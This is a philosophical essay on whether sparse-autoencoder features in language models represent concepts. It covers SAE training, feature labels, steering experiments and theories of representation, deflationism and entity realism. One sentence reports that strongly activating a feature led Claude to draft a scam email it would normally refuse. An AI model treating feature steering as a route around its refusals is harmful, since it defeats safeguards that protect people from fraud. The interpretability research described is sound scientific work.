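# What it means to say that a neural network's features represent concepts: minimal readings and the theory of representation

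## Features, concepts and the claim that one represents the other

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal activity and learned parameters. Researchers break a network's activity into units called features and commonly say that a feature represents a concept, such as a city, a mood or a kind of programming error. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what makes something, such as a brain state, a map or a thermometer reading, represent one thing and not another. Few interpretability researchers take sides in that dispute when they report results. Whether they can avoid it depends on what they mean when they say that a feature represents a concept.

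A typical example comes from a study by the AI company Anthropic of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write, "Features often represent human-interpretable concepts." The concepts they list range from single words to sentiments, plans and reasoning steps. In one case, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Between the features for Dallas and those that promote the word "Austin", the researchers found a group of features that they labelled "Texas", although the prompt never names Texas.

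According to the researchers, then, these features represent Texas. On a modest reading, this means only that the features are active when Texas matters to the text. But it could also mean that the activity is about Texas, roughly as a pin on a map is about a town, in which case the activity can be right or wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say in a note that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy", and the word "represent" is no clearer.

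### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so we can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the entries, which may be strongly present in one activation and absent from another.

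Individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up such lists, are poor candidates for representing concepts, because many of them are active for several apparently unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition as a hypothesis and point out that neurons with mixed roles can arise without it. The hypothesis has nonetheless led researchers to search for directions.

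Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on controlling the language in which a model answers, gives the encoder as

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $x$ is one activation, with $d$ entries. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a learned list of offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$, and ReLU sets every negative result to zero. The result $f(x)$ is a list of $m$ numbers, and its $j$-th entry, $f_j(x)$, is the strength of feature $j$ on that token. $m$ is much larger than $d$. For example, one published set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features at each layer, which is eight times $d$.

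The decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x)\,d_j$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{dec}}$ are again learned, and $d_j$ is the $j$-th column of the matrix, a direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is thus a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make a loss small, on average, over the activations from a large body of text. In the version that *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses, with the symbols matched to those above, the loss is

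$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, $\|f(x)\|_1$ is the sum of all the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ is the positive weight the researcher gives this sum. Because any feature activity increases the second term, training favours dictionaries that can rebuild a given activation from a handful of features out of tens of thousands. The penalty uses this sum rather than the number of active features, which would be more direct, because that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, as Barez and colleagues explain, and gradient descent needs a slope to follow.

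The penalty can also fall without any gain in sparsity. If every strength halves and every column of the decoder doubles in length, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty halves. Researchers therefore usually hold the columns at length one. Some drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest strengths for each token, a variant known as the Top-K SAE.

Training rewards only faithful reconstruction from few parts, and no term in the loss concerns concepts. Researchers therefore need further evidence to show that a direction in the dictionary is associated with Texas or sarcasm.

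### Labels and steering

A trained SAE produces a numbered list of directions without names. The list has tens of thousands or millions of entries, too many to name by hand, so researchers automate the work. They run the model over a large collection of text, record the passages on which a given feature is most active, and use a second language model to describe what those passages have in common. This description becomes the feature's label. For example, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines a feature in Llama 3.1 8B labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

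To score a label, researchers give it to a language model together with passages that were not used to write it, and have the model predict where the feature will be active. The score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activity. A high score means that the label separates text on which the feature is active from text on which it is inactive. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a high score does not establish that the feature has any causal role in the network's output, and that labels can score well even on random structure. The score also cannot distinguish between two labels that fit the same passages. For example, "mentions of coffee" and "mentions of the drink that people brew from roasted coffee beans" should score about the same. This is harmless here, but it will matter where the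 labels differ more.

Steering supplies evidence of another kind. Researchers change the strength of a feature while the model is running and observe what happens to the output. In the simplest form they replace the activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the direction $d_j$ they add, or remove if $\alpha$ is negative. The later layers then compute from $x'$ as they would from any activation.

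Lindsey and colleagues used an intervention of this sort to test their account of the Dallas prompt. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but is trained to reproduce the output of the model's neurons across several layers. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Disrupting the activity at random might well have spoiled the original answer, but it would have been very unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features the researchers had switched on.

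Steering can also use directions found without an SAE. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) obtained directions for 171 emotion words by averaging Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations over short stories about each emotion and subtracting the average across emotions. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players from their game results. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations on the words describing an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

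Results like these show that a direction affects what the model does. Researchers often go further and conclude that the direction represents a concept. In Anthropic's earlier work on Claude, activating one feature strongly enough led the model to draft a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. From effects of this kind, Anthropic concluded that its features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The inference is natural, but representation requires more than causal influence. A car's accelerator has a systematic effect on the car's speed, yet few people would say that the pedal represents speed. Theories of representation disagree about what else is required.

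### Two uses of "feature"

So far "feature" has meant something inside the model, but the literature uses the word less consistently. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from two influential papers. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. They also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to dogs. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly use the word for things a neuron might detect, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, but at one point they call the curve detectors themselves a feature. Barez and colleagues later define a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activation space, but write of "input features" when they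 discuss methods that trace an output back to pixels or tokens.

Authors who reserve "feature" for something inside the model differ in smaller ways. In *LangFIR* a feature is the direction $d_j$. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) it is the number $f_j(x)$, and a concept is a characteristic that an input may or may not have. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature's activation must predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. This is awkward for the present question because it makes a connection to some concept part of what "feature" means, so a direction without that connection would not count as a feature.

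From here on, a feature is a unit of the network's internal activity, usually a direction, that researchers treat as one item. This definition leaves open whether a feature has anything to do with a concept. It excludes properties of the text or of the outside world.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a paper map, the ink is the vehicle and the layout of the town is the content. In the claim that a feature represents Texas, the feature is the proposed vehicle and Texas is the proposed content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend these terms to interpretability researchers because they separate research into what a model represents from research into which parts of the model carry that content. A researcher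 can know that a model represents the language of its input without knowing where, or find a clean, steerable direction without knowing what it represents.

Williams and colleagues also define a vehicle as something whose function is to encode content. Mentioning function already favours some theories of representation over others, so while the choice of theory is open, it is safer to define a vehicle simply as the state that does the representing. They also note that in machine learning, "representation" can refer to any intermediate pattern of activity, whatever its role. In that sense, the claim about Texas would be almost empty. They presume that researchers chose the word because they have the stronger sense in mind. The labels support this, since there would be little reason to name a feature after Texas just to report that it is a pattern of activity.

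A vehicle that has content can misrepresent, meaning that it can be inaccurate. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast, for example, signals a fire when there is none. Suppose that a feature labelled "Texas" is active on a passage about Oklahoma that has no connection with Texas. This could mean that the feature represents Texas and has misfired, or that it represents something broader, perhaps the southern plains, and is accurate. The record of when the feature is active fits both interpretations.

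Philosophers take this problem seriously because one appealing account of content makes error impossible. If a feature represents whatever activates it, then the Oklahoma passage is part of what it represents, and so is the input behind every other apparent mistake. The feature's content becomes a long disjunction (Texas, or Oklahoma, or whatever else activates it), so it can never misrepresent anything. Anyone who wants to say that a feature misfires needs some standard for its content other than the full list of occasions on which it is active.

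### What could fix the content

A theory of representation explains what makes a state a representation and what gives it its content. Williams and colleagues illustrate the question of content by asking what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. They suggest that, for a direction in a neural network, the answer might lie in its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. The main families of theory differ over which of these relations matter most.

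Informational theories hold that a state represents the condition it reliably correlates with, somewhat as a tree's rings carry information about its age. If correlation alone were enough, a state could never misrepresent anything, so defenders such as Fred Dretske restrict which correlations count.

According to teleological theories, a state's content is determined by what evolution, learning or some other process selected the state to do. If natural selection preserved a state in frogs because it guided them to flies, the state represents flies (or perhaps food), and it misrepresents when a pellet sets it off.

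According to structural theories, vehicles have content because the relations among them mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. A single direction would then have its content only as part of a larger arrangement, such as one in which the directions for American states are related to one another roughly as the states are.

According to use-based theories, what a state represents depends on what the rest of the system does with it, including the inferences it takes part in and the behaviour it leads to. On such a view, there is a good case that the Texas features represent Texas, because together with the features for "capital" they promote "Austin", and replacing them with California features yields "Sacramento".

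The families of theories can agree about an easy case and disagree about a slightly harder one. A direction might be active on text about Texas and on text about cattle ranching anywhere in the world, but always affect the output in the way appropriate to Texas. A simple informational theory gives it the content "Texas or ranching", while a use-based theory supports "Texas". On a teleological theory, the content depends on what the direction contributed during training, and on whether training counts as selection at all. On a structural theory, it depends on the direction's position among many other directions. A researcher who had the label, its score and a set of steering results would still need a view about which of these facts bear on content to know which verdict to report.

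Researchers often report that features represent concepts, mostly without holding a theory of representation. It is unclear whether someone who says that a feature represents Texas has to choose among such theories. They may not have to if the claim can be read minimally, as a statement that has definite truth conditions but leaves open what makes it true. Some philosophers of science treat electrons in a similar way. They accept that electrons exist because physicists can manipulate them, but withhold belief from any particular theory of what electrons are. Alternatively, anyone who uses the word "represents" seriously may have already begun to choose a theory.

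## What a minimal reading of a representation claim says

Philosophers would call a minimal reading of a representation claim truth-conditional, but the term could apply to either the researcher's sentence or the feature's activity. The sentence "This feature represents coffee" has truth conditions. The feature's activity may have similar conditions, since it can be accurate or inaccurate on a given token if the feature represents anything.

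Suppose that the coffee feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a passage about coffins that doesn't mention coffee. If the feature represents coffee, the researcher's claim that it does is true, but the feature's activity on that passage is inaccurate. If it represents words beginning with "coff", the claim is false and the activity is accurate. Whether the claim is true is therefore a separate question from whether the feature's activity is accurate.

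### Two readings of one claim

The disquotational reading gives the truth conditions of the sentence:

> "F represents C" is true if and only if F represents C.

On a minimal reading, "The coffee feature represents coffee" is true if and only if the coffee feature represents coffee. This reading is called disquotational because the right-hand side repeats the sentence without its quotation marks. It does not analyse "represents", so it informs only someone who already understands that word.

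The accuracy-condition reading concerns the activity:

> F represents C just in case F's activity is accurate when C is present and inaccurate when C is not present.

On this reading, the coffee feature represents coffee if and only if its activity is accurate where coffee is present and inaccurate elsewhere, as in the passage about coffins. The feature could therefore often be active where coffee is absent and still represent coffee.

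A researcher who adopts this reading has to decide whether "present" means that the text mentions coffee or that there is coffee in the situation it describes. The sentence "There is no coffee in the house" fits only the first meaning. The condition also has to cover possible occasions as well as recorded ones. Otherwise, a feature that researchers had only seen active on passages about both coffee and breakfast would represent both. The condition does not cover misses, when the feature stays inactive although the text is about coffee, but a stricter version would count those as inaccurate too.

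Philosophers often understand representation roughly as having truth conditions, in a broad sense that includes accuracy and satisfaction conditions. Mendelovici reports that David Papineau holds this view. Papineau compares sensory experiences to marks on paper, which could have had the same shapes but represented something else. The same seems true of a feature, whose direction in activation space identifies the vehicle but does not by itself determine when its activity is accurate.

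### Truth without a theory of truth

The disquotational reading borrows its form from the philosophy of truth. Traditional theories try to say what truth consists in, such as correspondence to the facts or coherence with a set of beliefs. Deflationists think that truth has no nature of this sort to discover. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) explains, they hold that one schema captures everything significant about the notion:

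$$\langle p \rangle \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

W. V. Quine applied the schema to sentences. He argued that to call the sentence "Snow is white" true is just to call snow white. The word "true" is still useful because it lets us generalise. Without it, someone who thinks that everything Smith says is true could express this only with an endless list of sentences like "If Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs."

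Paul Horwich applies the schema to propositions, which are what sentences express, and calls his view minimalism. He accepts that truth is a property but denies that it has an underlying nature. The proposition that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela is true because of the country's political history, and the proposition that the earth revolves around the sun is true because of the physics of the solar system. According to the deflationist, the two truths share no further explanation.

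In 1967 Donald Davidson proposed that a theory could give the meanings of a language's sentences by specifying the conditions under which each is true. An English speaker who learns that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white has learned something about what the German sentence means. Davidson assumes that we understand "true" and uses the schema to explain the sentence, whereas Quine and Horwich assume that we understand the sentence and use the schema to explain "true". Critics of deflationism, starting with Michael Dummett, object that the schema cannot explain both truth and meaning at once. Horwich compares the predicament to having one equation with two unknowns. The comparison is a useful warning, though several philosophers dispute that the two projects conflict.

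The disquotational reading gives the truth conditions of "F represents C" only to people who already know what "represents" means, so it cannot explain the word. The accuracy-condition reading has a similar limit. It explains representation in terms of accuracy, which is circular if a feature's activity counts as accurate when what the feature represents is present.

Philosophers with a substantial theory of truth also accept the schema, but think there is more to say about truth. A researcher can therefore adopt the disquotational reading without being a deflationist. If she wants to stay neutral between use-based theories of content and their rivals, however, she should not rely on Horwich's whole position. Horwich (1998) says in *Truth* that minimalism requires a use theory of meaning, which would be an odd starting point for her even though it is about words rather than features.

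### The argument for neutrality

The neutrality claim says that a researcher who asserts a representation claim, minimally read, takes on no theory of representation. The argument for it has four premises:

1. An assertion commits the speaker to its truth conditions and to what follows from them.
2. We can state the truth conditions of "F represents C" while leaving "represents" unanalysed.
3. A theory of representation says what makes something represent.
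4. No such theory follows from the truth conditions of "F represents C".

The conclusion is that someone who asserts "F represents C" has not committed herself to any theory of representation.

Premise 1 starts from something close to a platitude, that to assert something is to present it as true. According to *The Truth About Deflationism* (1995), this is one of the principles that Crispin Wright expects any account of truth to respect. But the argument works only if the premise means that an assertion commits the speaker to these things and nothing else. This is doubtful, because someone who asserts something normally also conveys that she has grounds for it. The argument can therefore show at most that the claim's content is neutral, not that its grounds are.

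Premise 2 assumes that "represents" already has a definite meaning, though it looks trivially true for the disquotational reading. Deflationists about truth face a similar problem. If the words "Snow is white" meant that grass is red, they would not be true just because snow was white. Hartry Field answers that the schema applies to sentences that already have their meaning. In machine learning, "represents" has both a weak and a strong sense, so the word is ambiguous on both sides of the "if and only if" in the disquotational reading.

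The accuracy-condition reading removes the ambiguity, but it needs a standard of accuracy. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022), a paper about brains and artificial networks, gives the example of a rope that triggers someone's mental representation of a snake. This is an error only if that representation is supposed to indicate snakes, and the paper then raises the question of what it means for part of a system to be supposed to indicate anything. Teleological and use-based theories would give different answers, and the accuracy-condition reading is compatible with either.

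The minimal reading is not neutral about everything, though. It does not by itself refute the crude theory that a feature represents whatever activates it, because on that theory a feature is never active in the absence of what it represents. But a researcher who says that the coffee feature represents coffee, and that it misfires on coffins, has ruled the theory out. This matters little for the main families of theory, which all try to make room for error. It matters more in interpretability, where an operational definition may equate representing something with passing a measurement.

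Premise 3 fits the informational, teleological, structural and use-based theories well enough. It is less clear how to treat deflationary accounts of content, such as Frances Egan's, on which no substantive relation connects a vehicle to what it is about. These accounts are also positions on what representation is, so a neutral researcher cannot assume them either. The minimal reading leaves open whether such a relation exists.

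Most of the difficulty is in premise 4. Some requirements may follow from the ordinary meaning of "represents". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) follows an earlier paper by Harding in holding that activations count as representations only if they carry information, the system uses them, and they can misrepresent. If these requirements are part of the word's meaning, anyone who makes a representation claim accepts them. But they don't determine what a representation's content is. For example, the direction that is active on both Texas and cattle ranching could meet all three requirements, and the theories could still assign it different contents.

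A more serious problem comes from the phrase "follows from". On a view that goes back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, the truth conditions of a sentence are the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Suppose some teleological theory is necessarily true. Then a feature represents coffee in exactly the worlds where training selected it to signal coffee. On this view, the two descriptions have the same truth conditions, so a researcher who asserts one is committed to the other, even if she has never heard of the theory.

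I think the natural defence is to compare the claim with ordinary talk about water.

The claim that a glass contains water can be true only if the glass contains H₂O, but people made such claims for thousands of years without accepting any theory about H₂O. The neutrality claim requires only that people can make a claim without accepting a theory about what its truth requires. Premise 4 holds if "follows" means that a competent speaker could work something out from the claim itself.

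Researchers who use this defence could still be wrong for another reason. If the correct theory of representation says that content requires selection, and training does not count as selection, their representation claims are false however minimally they meant them.

### Commitment to representations

The argument does not show that a representation claim commits the speaker to nothing. Quine's work on ontology helps to separate the commitments it carries from those it does not. In his 1948 essay *On What There Is*, he proposed that we are committed to whatever our quantified statements need in order to be true. From "The coffee feature represents coffee" it follows that

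$$\exists x\,(x \text{ is a feature} \wedge x \text{ represents coffee})$$

A researcher who makes the claim must therefore accept that something in the network represents coffee, and so that at least one representation exists. The formula does not specify what $x$ must be like to represent coffee. Similarly, someone who says that some stars are older than the sun must accept that stars exist, but need not accept any particular account of how they form.

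Quine's test also doesn't commit her to the relation of representing as an entity. Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, point out that a philosopher might reject all properties, accept one for every predicate, or accept only those that explain something. On the last policy, whether representing coffee is a real relation depends on whether it explains anything, and we can't tell that from the formula.

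### Field's objection

The best-known objection to stopping at a schema concerns the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, which inspired Quine's view of truth. In the 1930s, Tarski defined truth for certain formal languages without using any undefined semantic terms, and many philosophers concluded that he had made the notion scientifically respectable. Field (1972) argued in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* that Tarski had only reduced truth to other semantic notions, such as the relation between a name and the thing it denotes. Tarski eliminated those notions with lists. In effect, on his account, a German name denotes an object if and only if the name is "Frankreich" and the object is France, or the name is "Deutschland" and the object is Germany, and so on.

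Field compares this with valence, a number that chemists assign to an element to describe how it combines with others. A nineteenth-century chemist could have defined valence with a list giving potassium +1, sulphur −2 and so on. The list would have been correct but would not have explained why potassium has a valence of +1. Chemists could explain that only in the early twentieth century, once they understood the structure of atoms. Field thinks anyone who believes that all facts have a physical basis owes a similar explanation of reference. He remarks that if lists were enough, we could make witchcraft scientifically respectable by listing every witch with her victims.

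The labels of an SAE's features form a list of this kind, which might pair one feature with coffee, another with Texas, and so on for every feature. An English speaker can produce "'Texas' denotes Texas" by repeating a word, but a feature is not a word of English, so the researcher has to find out what to write next to it, as a translator has to find out that "Deutschland" goes with "Germany". Even a perfect list would not give the meanings of another SAE's features.

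Deflationists reply that truth is not like valence, because chemists use valence to explain how elements combine, whereas "true" is only a device for generalising. *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism* rejects a physically reducible concept of truth on the grounds that it explains nothing. Field himself later developed a deflationary view.

The reply works better for truth than for representation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary gets to a party because her belief about the address is true. A deflationist can say instead that the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue and Mary believes it is. This avoids the word "true" but still attributes content to her belief. Likewise, we can replace "The feature's activity was accurate" with "The feature represents coffee, it was active, and coffee was present", which removes "accurate" but keeps "represents". Deflationism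 about truth therefore does not answer Field's question when we ask it about features.

Still, Field does not criticise chemists for using the word "valence" before they could explain it. He thinks its usefulness gave them good reason to expect an explanation. His objection therefore applies to anyone who says that no theory of representation is needed, but not to a researcher who makes representation claims before she has such a theory.

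### Boghossian's objection

A view that goes beyond the minimal reading holds that there are no facts about what features represent, only a useful way of talking. Paul Boghossian argued in *The Status of Content* (1990) that such a view of content is unstable. Wright recalls in *Eliminative Materialism* (1993) that arguments from Quine, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had already cast doubt on whether content is real.

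As Devitt and Rey present him, Boghossian argues against the view that "has the truth condition *p*" refers to no property and that sentences containing it have no truth conditions. He argues that, on a deflationary understanding of "true", every sentence has truth conditions because the schema supplies them. Saying that some sentences lack them therefore requires a more robust notion of truth. Boghossian takes this to presuppose that "true" refers to a real property. Since the view is that there are no such properties, it contradicts its own presupposition.

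Devitt and Rey object to the step from the robust notion to the real property. An atheist can deny that anything is divine without presupposing a property of divinity. Similarly, someone can use a robust notion of truth just to deny that it applies to anything. She can even say that it is false, in the deflationary sense, that any sentence has robust truth conditions. This objection seems right, and it saves her view from incoherence, but it does not make the view plausible. Devitt and Rey add that defenders of the view must still explain what people are doing when they talk about meaning and belief.

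Boghossian's argument does not directly threaten the minimal reading, because the reading does not deny that there are facts about content. But the argument's opening step limits what the reading can achieve. If the schema supplies truth conditions for every sentence, it also supplies them for "This feature is bewitched." So a researcher cannot show that representation claims describe a real aspect of a network by pointing out that they have disquotational truth conditions.

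### Asserting, justifying and explaining

The case for neutrality is strongest when a researcher only asserts that a feature represents coffee, because she can understand the sentence and present it as true without a theory of representation. Justifying the claim is a separate task, since a claim can be true without being justified, or the reverse. Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, asks what justifies us in attributing representations at all. For a feature, the evidence would be activation records and steering results, and the researcher needs some reason to think that these bear on what the feature represents.

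In *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, Drayson (2025) discusses the same gap in neuroscience. She argues against Thomson and Piccinini, who say that scientists routinely observe representations in the brain. They count a sensory signal as a representation if it carries information about something outside the system, belongs to a systematic mapping between signals and external states, and guides behaviour. Drayson replies that anyone who applies these criteria already has a theoretical concept of representation. In her view, scientists observe neural activity and its correlations, and infer that the activity is representational.

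Her point also applies to features, but justifying a claim about what a feature represents may not require a complete theory of representation. If all the main theories agree that a feature represents Texas, the evidence supports that claim whichever theory is correct. But for the direction that responds to both Texas and ranching, a researcher would have to rely on at least part of a theory to justify a claim about what it represents.

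*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests another way to justify representation claims. The paper concedes that it is not entirely clear whether activations are really about the world, and responds with a version of the no-miracles argument, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Applied to features, the argument would be that explanations in terms of represented concepts succeed too often for the representations to be a fiction. This justification depends on whether representation explains anything.

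Williams and colleagues hold that when researchers explain a system's behaviour by its features, they are trying to explain it by the system's internal representations. A researcher might say that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" because some of its features represented Texas. But she could also say that certain directions were strongly present and that the later layers computed "Austin" from them. This explanation mentions only the vehicles, not their content, yet it seems to include all the causes. *What does it mean to represent?* makes a similar point with a row of dominoes. The second tile passes the fall of the first on to the third, but we gain nothing by saying that the second represents the first.

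Attributing content to features might make explanations more general. If the features represent Texas, this would explain why they contribute to correct answers about both the state's capital and its largest city. Such an explanation should also cover what would have happened if the features had represented something else. If they had represented Oklahoma, the model would presumably have answered "Oklahoma City". Field noticed that lists of denotations don't help with suppositions like this, such as what would follow if people had used "Germany" to denote France. A list records what each item stands for, but not what would have to change for it to stand for something else. For the features to have represented Oklahoma, perhaps different text would have had to activate them, or training would have had to select them for something else, or the later layers would have had to use them differently.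 Informational, teleological and use-based theories favour these three answers respectively. A researcher can say that the features represent Texas without choosing among the theories, but it is hard to see how she could use that fact to explain the model's answer without starting to choose.

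## Entity realism: believing in a thing without believing a theory of it

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about electrons. Physicists have changed their theories of the electron several times and still believed in electrons. Entity realists think this is reasonable, since physicists can manipulate electrons whichever theory is correct. Someone might hope to argue in the same way that we can accept that a feature represents Texas without joining the debate about representation.

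### Theories and the things they mention

Ian Hacking, who coined the term "entity realism", contrasted it in 1983 with realism about theories. A realist about theories holds that science aims at true theories, and that the world makes a theory true or false regardless of what we know. A realist about entities holds only that many of the unobservable things theories mention really exist.

Hacking thought that a theory could be true even if the things it describes don't exist, and that we can believe in a thing without believing any theory of it, as Sankey (2012) explains in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*. A theory that says there are quarks would ordinarily require quarks to exist. But if we used a method of Bertrand Russell's to treat the word "quark" as shorthand for a complicated statement about things we can observe, the theory could be true even if there were no quarks. Physicists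 also use incompatible models of the electron for different purposes and take none of them as literally true, but they don't doubt that there are electrons.

The history of science makes it attractive to believe in the entities alone. In 1981 Larry Laudan answered the no-miracles argument with a long list of successful theories that were false and whose central terms referred to nothing. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, counts Hacking among the philosophers who responded by believing only parts of a successful theory.

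### Hacking's argument from experiment

Hacking's best-known example is a search for free quarks, which a friend described to him. The physicists put an electric charge on a very cold niobium ball weighing less than a ten-thousandth of a gram, and then changed the charge gradually. If $e$ is the size of the charge on one electron, an ordinary ball can only have a charge of

$$q = ne$$

where $n$ is a whole number, which may be negative or zero. A loose quark on the ball would shift this by a third of a unit:

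$$q = \left(n \pm \tfrac{1}{3}\right)e$$

The charge on an ordinary ball passes through zero as it changes from negative to positive. If the ball carries a free quark, its charge can never be exactly zero, so the physicists looked for a ball whose charge changed sign without passing through zero.

Hacking asked how the physicists changed the ball's charge. His friend said they sprayed it with positrons to increase the charge or with electrons to decrease it. Hacking wrote that he had been a scientific realist from that day on, because "if you can spray them then they are real." He meant the electrons and positrons, which the physicists were already using as tools to test a hypothesis about quarks.

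He also discussed a machine called PEGGY II, which fired electrons whose spins mostly pointed the same way. Physicists used it to show that certain weak interactions between particles differ from their mirror images. Sidzińska reports in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* that the machine depended on a property of gallium arsenide that researchers had found by chance in an unrelated experiment. Hacking remarked that PEGGY II would keep working even if physicists had to radically revise their theory of electrons.

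Hacking argues that experimenters know some of the causal properties of electrons and rely on this knowledge to design new devices that use electrons to affect something else. Once such devices work often enough, he thinks, experimenters can't seriously doubt that there are electrons. He calls the knowledge they rely on "home truths". According to Miller, these are low-level generalisations about properties such as mass, spin and charge, and they depend only slightly on theory. Experimenters can share them while disagreeing about what an electron ultimately is.

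Hacking denied that he was inferring the existence of electrons from the success of the devices, since experimenters already take electrons for granted when they design an electron gun. Sankey, following David Resnik, replies that the argument is still an inference from success, because it persuades us only insofar as the devices' success would be very hard to explain if there were no electrons. This seems right, since the order in which experimenters form their beliefs does not settle what justifies them.

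Miller considers whether Hacking could mean instead that experimenters cannot do their work without treating electrons as real. But this would show only that experimenters have to believe in electrons, just as religious practice may require belief in God. Showing that electrons exist, or that anyone else should believe in them, would take a further argument.

Even if the argument is an inference from success, it has an advantage over the usual one because it appeals to a narrower kind of success. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but according to Sidzińska, they did not use phlogiston to produce or affect anything else. Laudan's list is therefore a weaker objection to this argument. Critics have replied that scientists sometimes manipulate things that turn out not to exist, so the criterion may still count some nonexistent things as real.

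Hacking's standard also excludes a lot. It gives us no warrant for believing in black holes, because nobody can use them as tools, and Hacking excluded neutrinos too. Sidzińska points out that the criterion need only be sufficient, so an entity that fails it may still be real. But many realists want a reason to believe in black holes as well.

### Cartwright's argument from causal explanation

Nancy Cartwright defended a similar position in the same year, starting from a distinction between theoretical and causal explanations, which Khalili (2023) describes in *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism*. A theoretical explanation relies on laws, and a law can be useful without being true. For example, the ideal gas law helps explain why the pressure in a sealed tin rises when we heat it, although no real gas obeys the law exactly.

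Causal explanations are different. If a physicist says that an ion caused a track in a cloud chamber, but there was no ion, she has not explained the track. In Cartwright's words, "to accept the explanation is to admit the cause." Like Hacking, Cartwright thinks we test such claims by manipulating the cause to see whether the effect changes as it should. But she doesn't require that anyone use the entity as a tool for studying something else, only that it play an essential part in the causal explanation of something we can observe.

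A sceptic can resist this by treating the explanation as useful without accepting it as true. Nanay prefers Hacking's method partly because Cartwright's depends on a specific view of how causal explanation relates to causation, which critics find easier to attack.

Representation raises a further difficulty. Suppose we accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" because certain directions were strongly present in its activations. Cartwright's principle then commits us to believing that those directions exist. For it to commit us also to believing that they represent Texas, their content must be part of the cause, but the explanation that mentions only the vehicles already seemed to include all the causes.

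### How "electron" can refer if the theories are false

Entity realism also assumes that people can refer to a thing even when most of their beliefs about it are false. If most of what physicists have believed about electrons is false, it is not obvious that they were talking about electrons, let alone that they were all talking about the same thing.

On the description theory of reference, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Russell, a term refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. If J. J. Thomson and Niels Bohr described electrons in incompatible ways, then at least one of them used the word "electron" to refer to something else or to nothing. Realism about entities would then depend on having a true theory after all.

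Hacking avoided this by adopting Hilary Putnam's causal account of reference. On this account, people can point to certain electrical phenomena and introduce the word "electron" for whatever is responsible for them. The word then refers to that cause even if they later describe it badly. Thomson, Bohr and Robert Millikan could therefore hold different theories and still, as Hacking put it, be finding out about the same kind of thing.

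A purely causal account makes reference too easy. Burning has a cause, so if "phlogiston" had meant only "whatever causes burning", it would have referred to that cause. Chemists concluded that there was no phlogiston because nothing fitted the rest of what they meant by the word. Sankey therefore thinks that some description must help fix the reference of a theoretical term, and that this moves entity realism closer to realism about theories.

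Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny raise another problem, which applies even to things we can see. Someone who points at a tiger and says "Let's call that a tiger" could be naming the species, the animal kingdom or striped things in general. Pointing does not settle which, so she needs some idea of the sort of thing she is naming. A researcher who pointed to a steerable direction and called it a representation would face the same problem, because the direction also belongs to other kinds, such as patterns of activity and causes of certain words.

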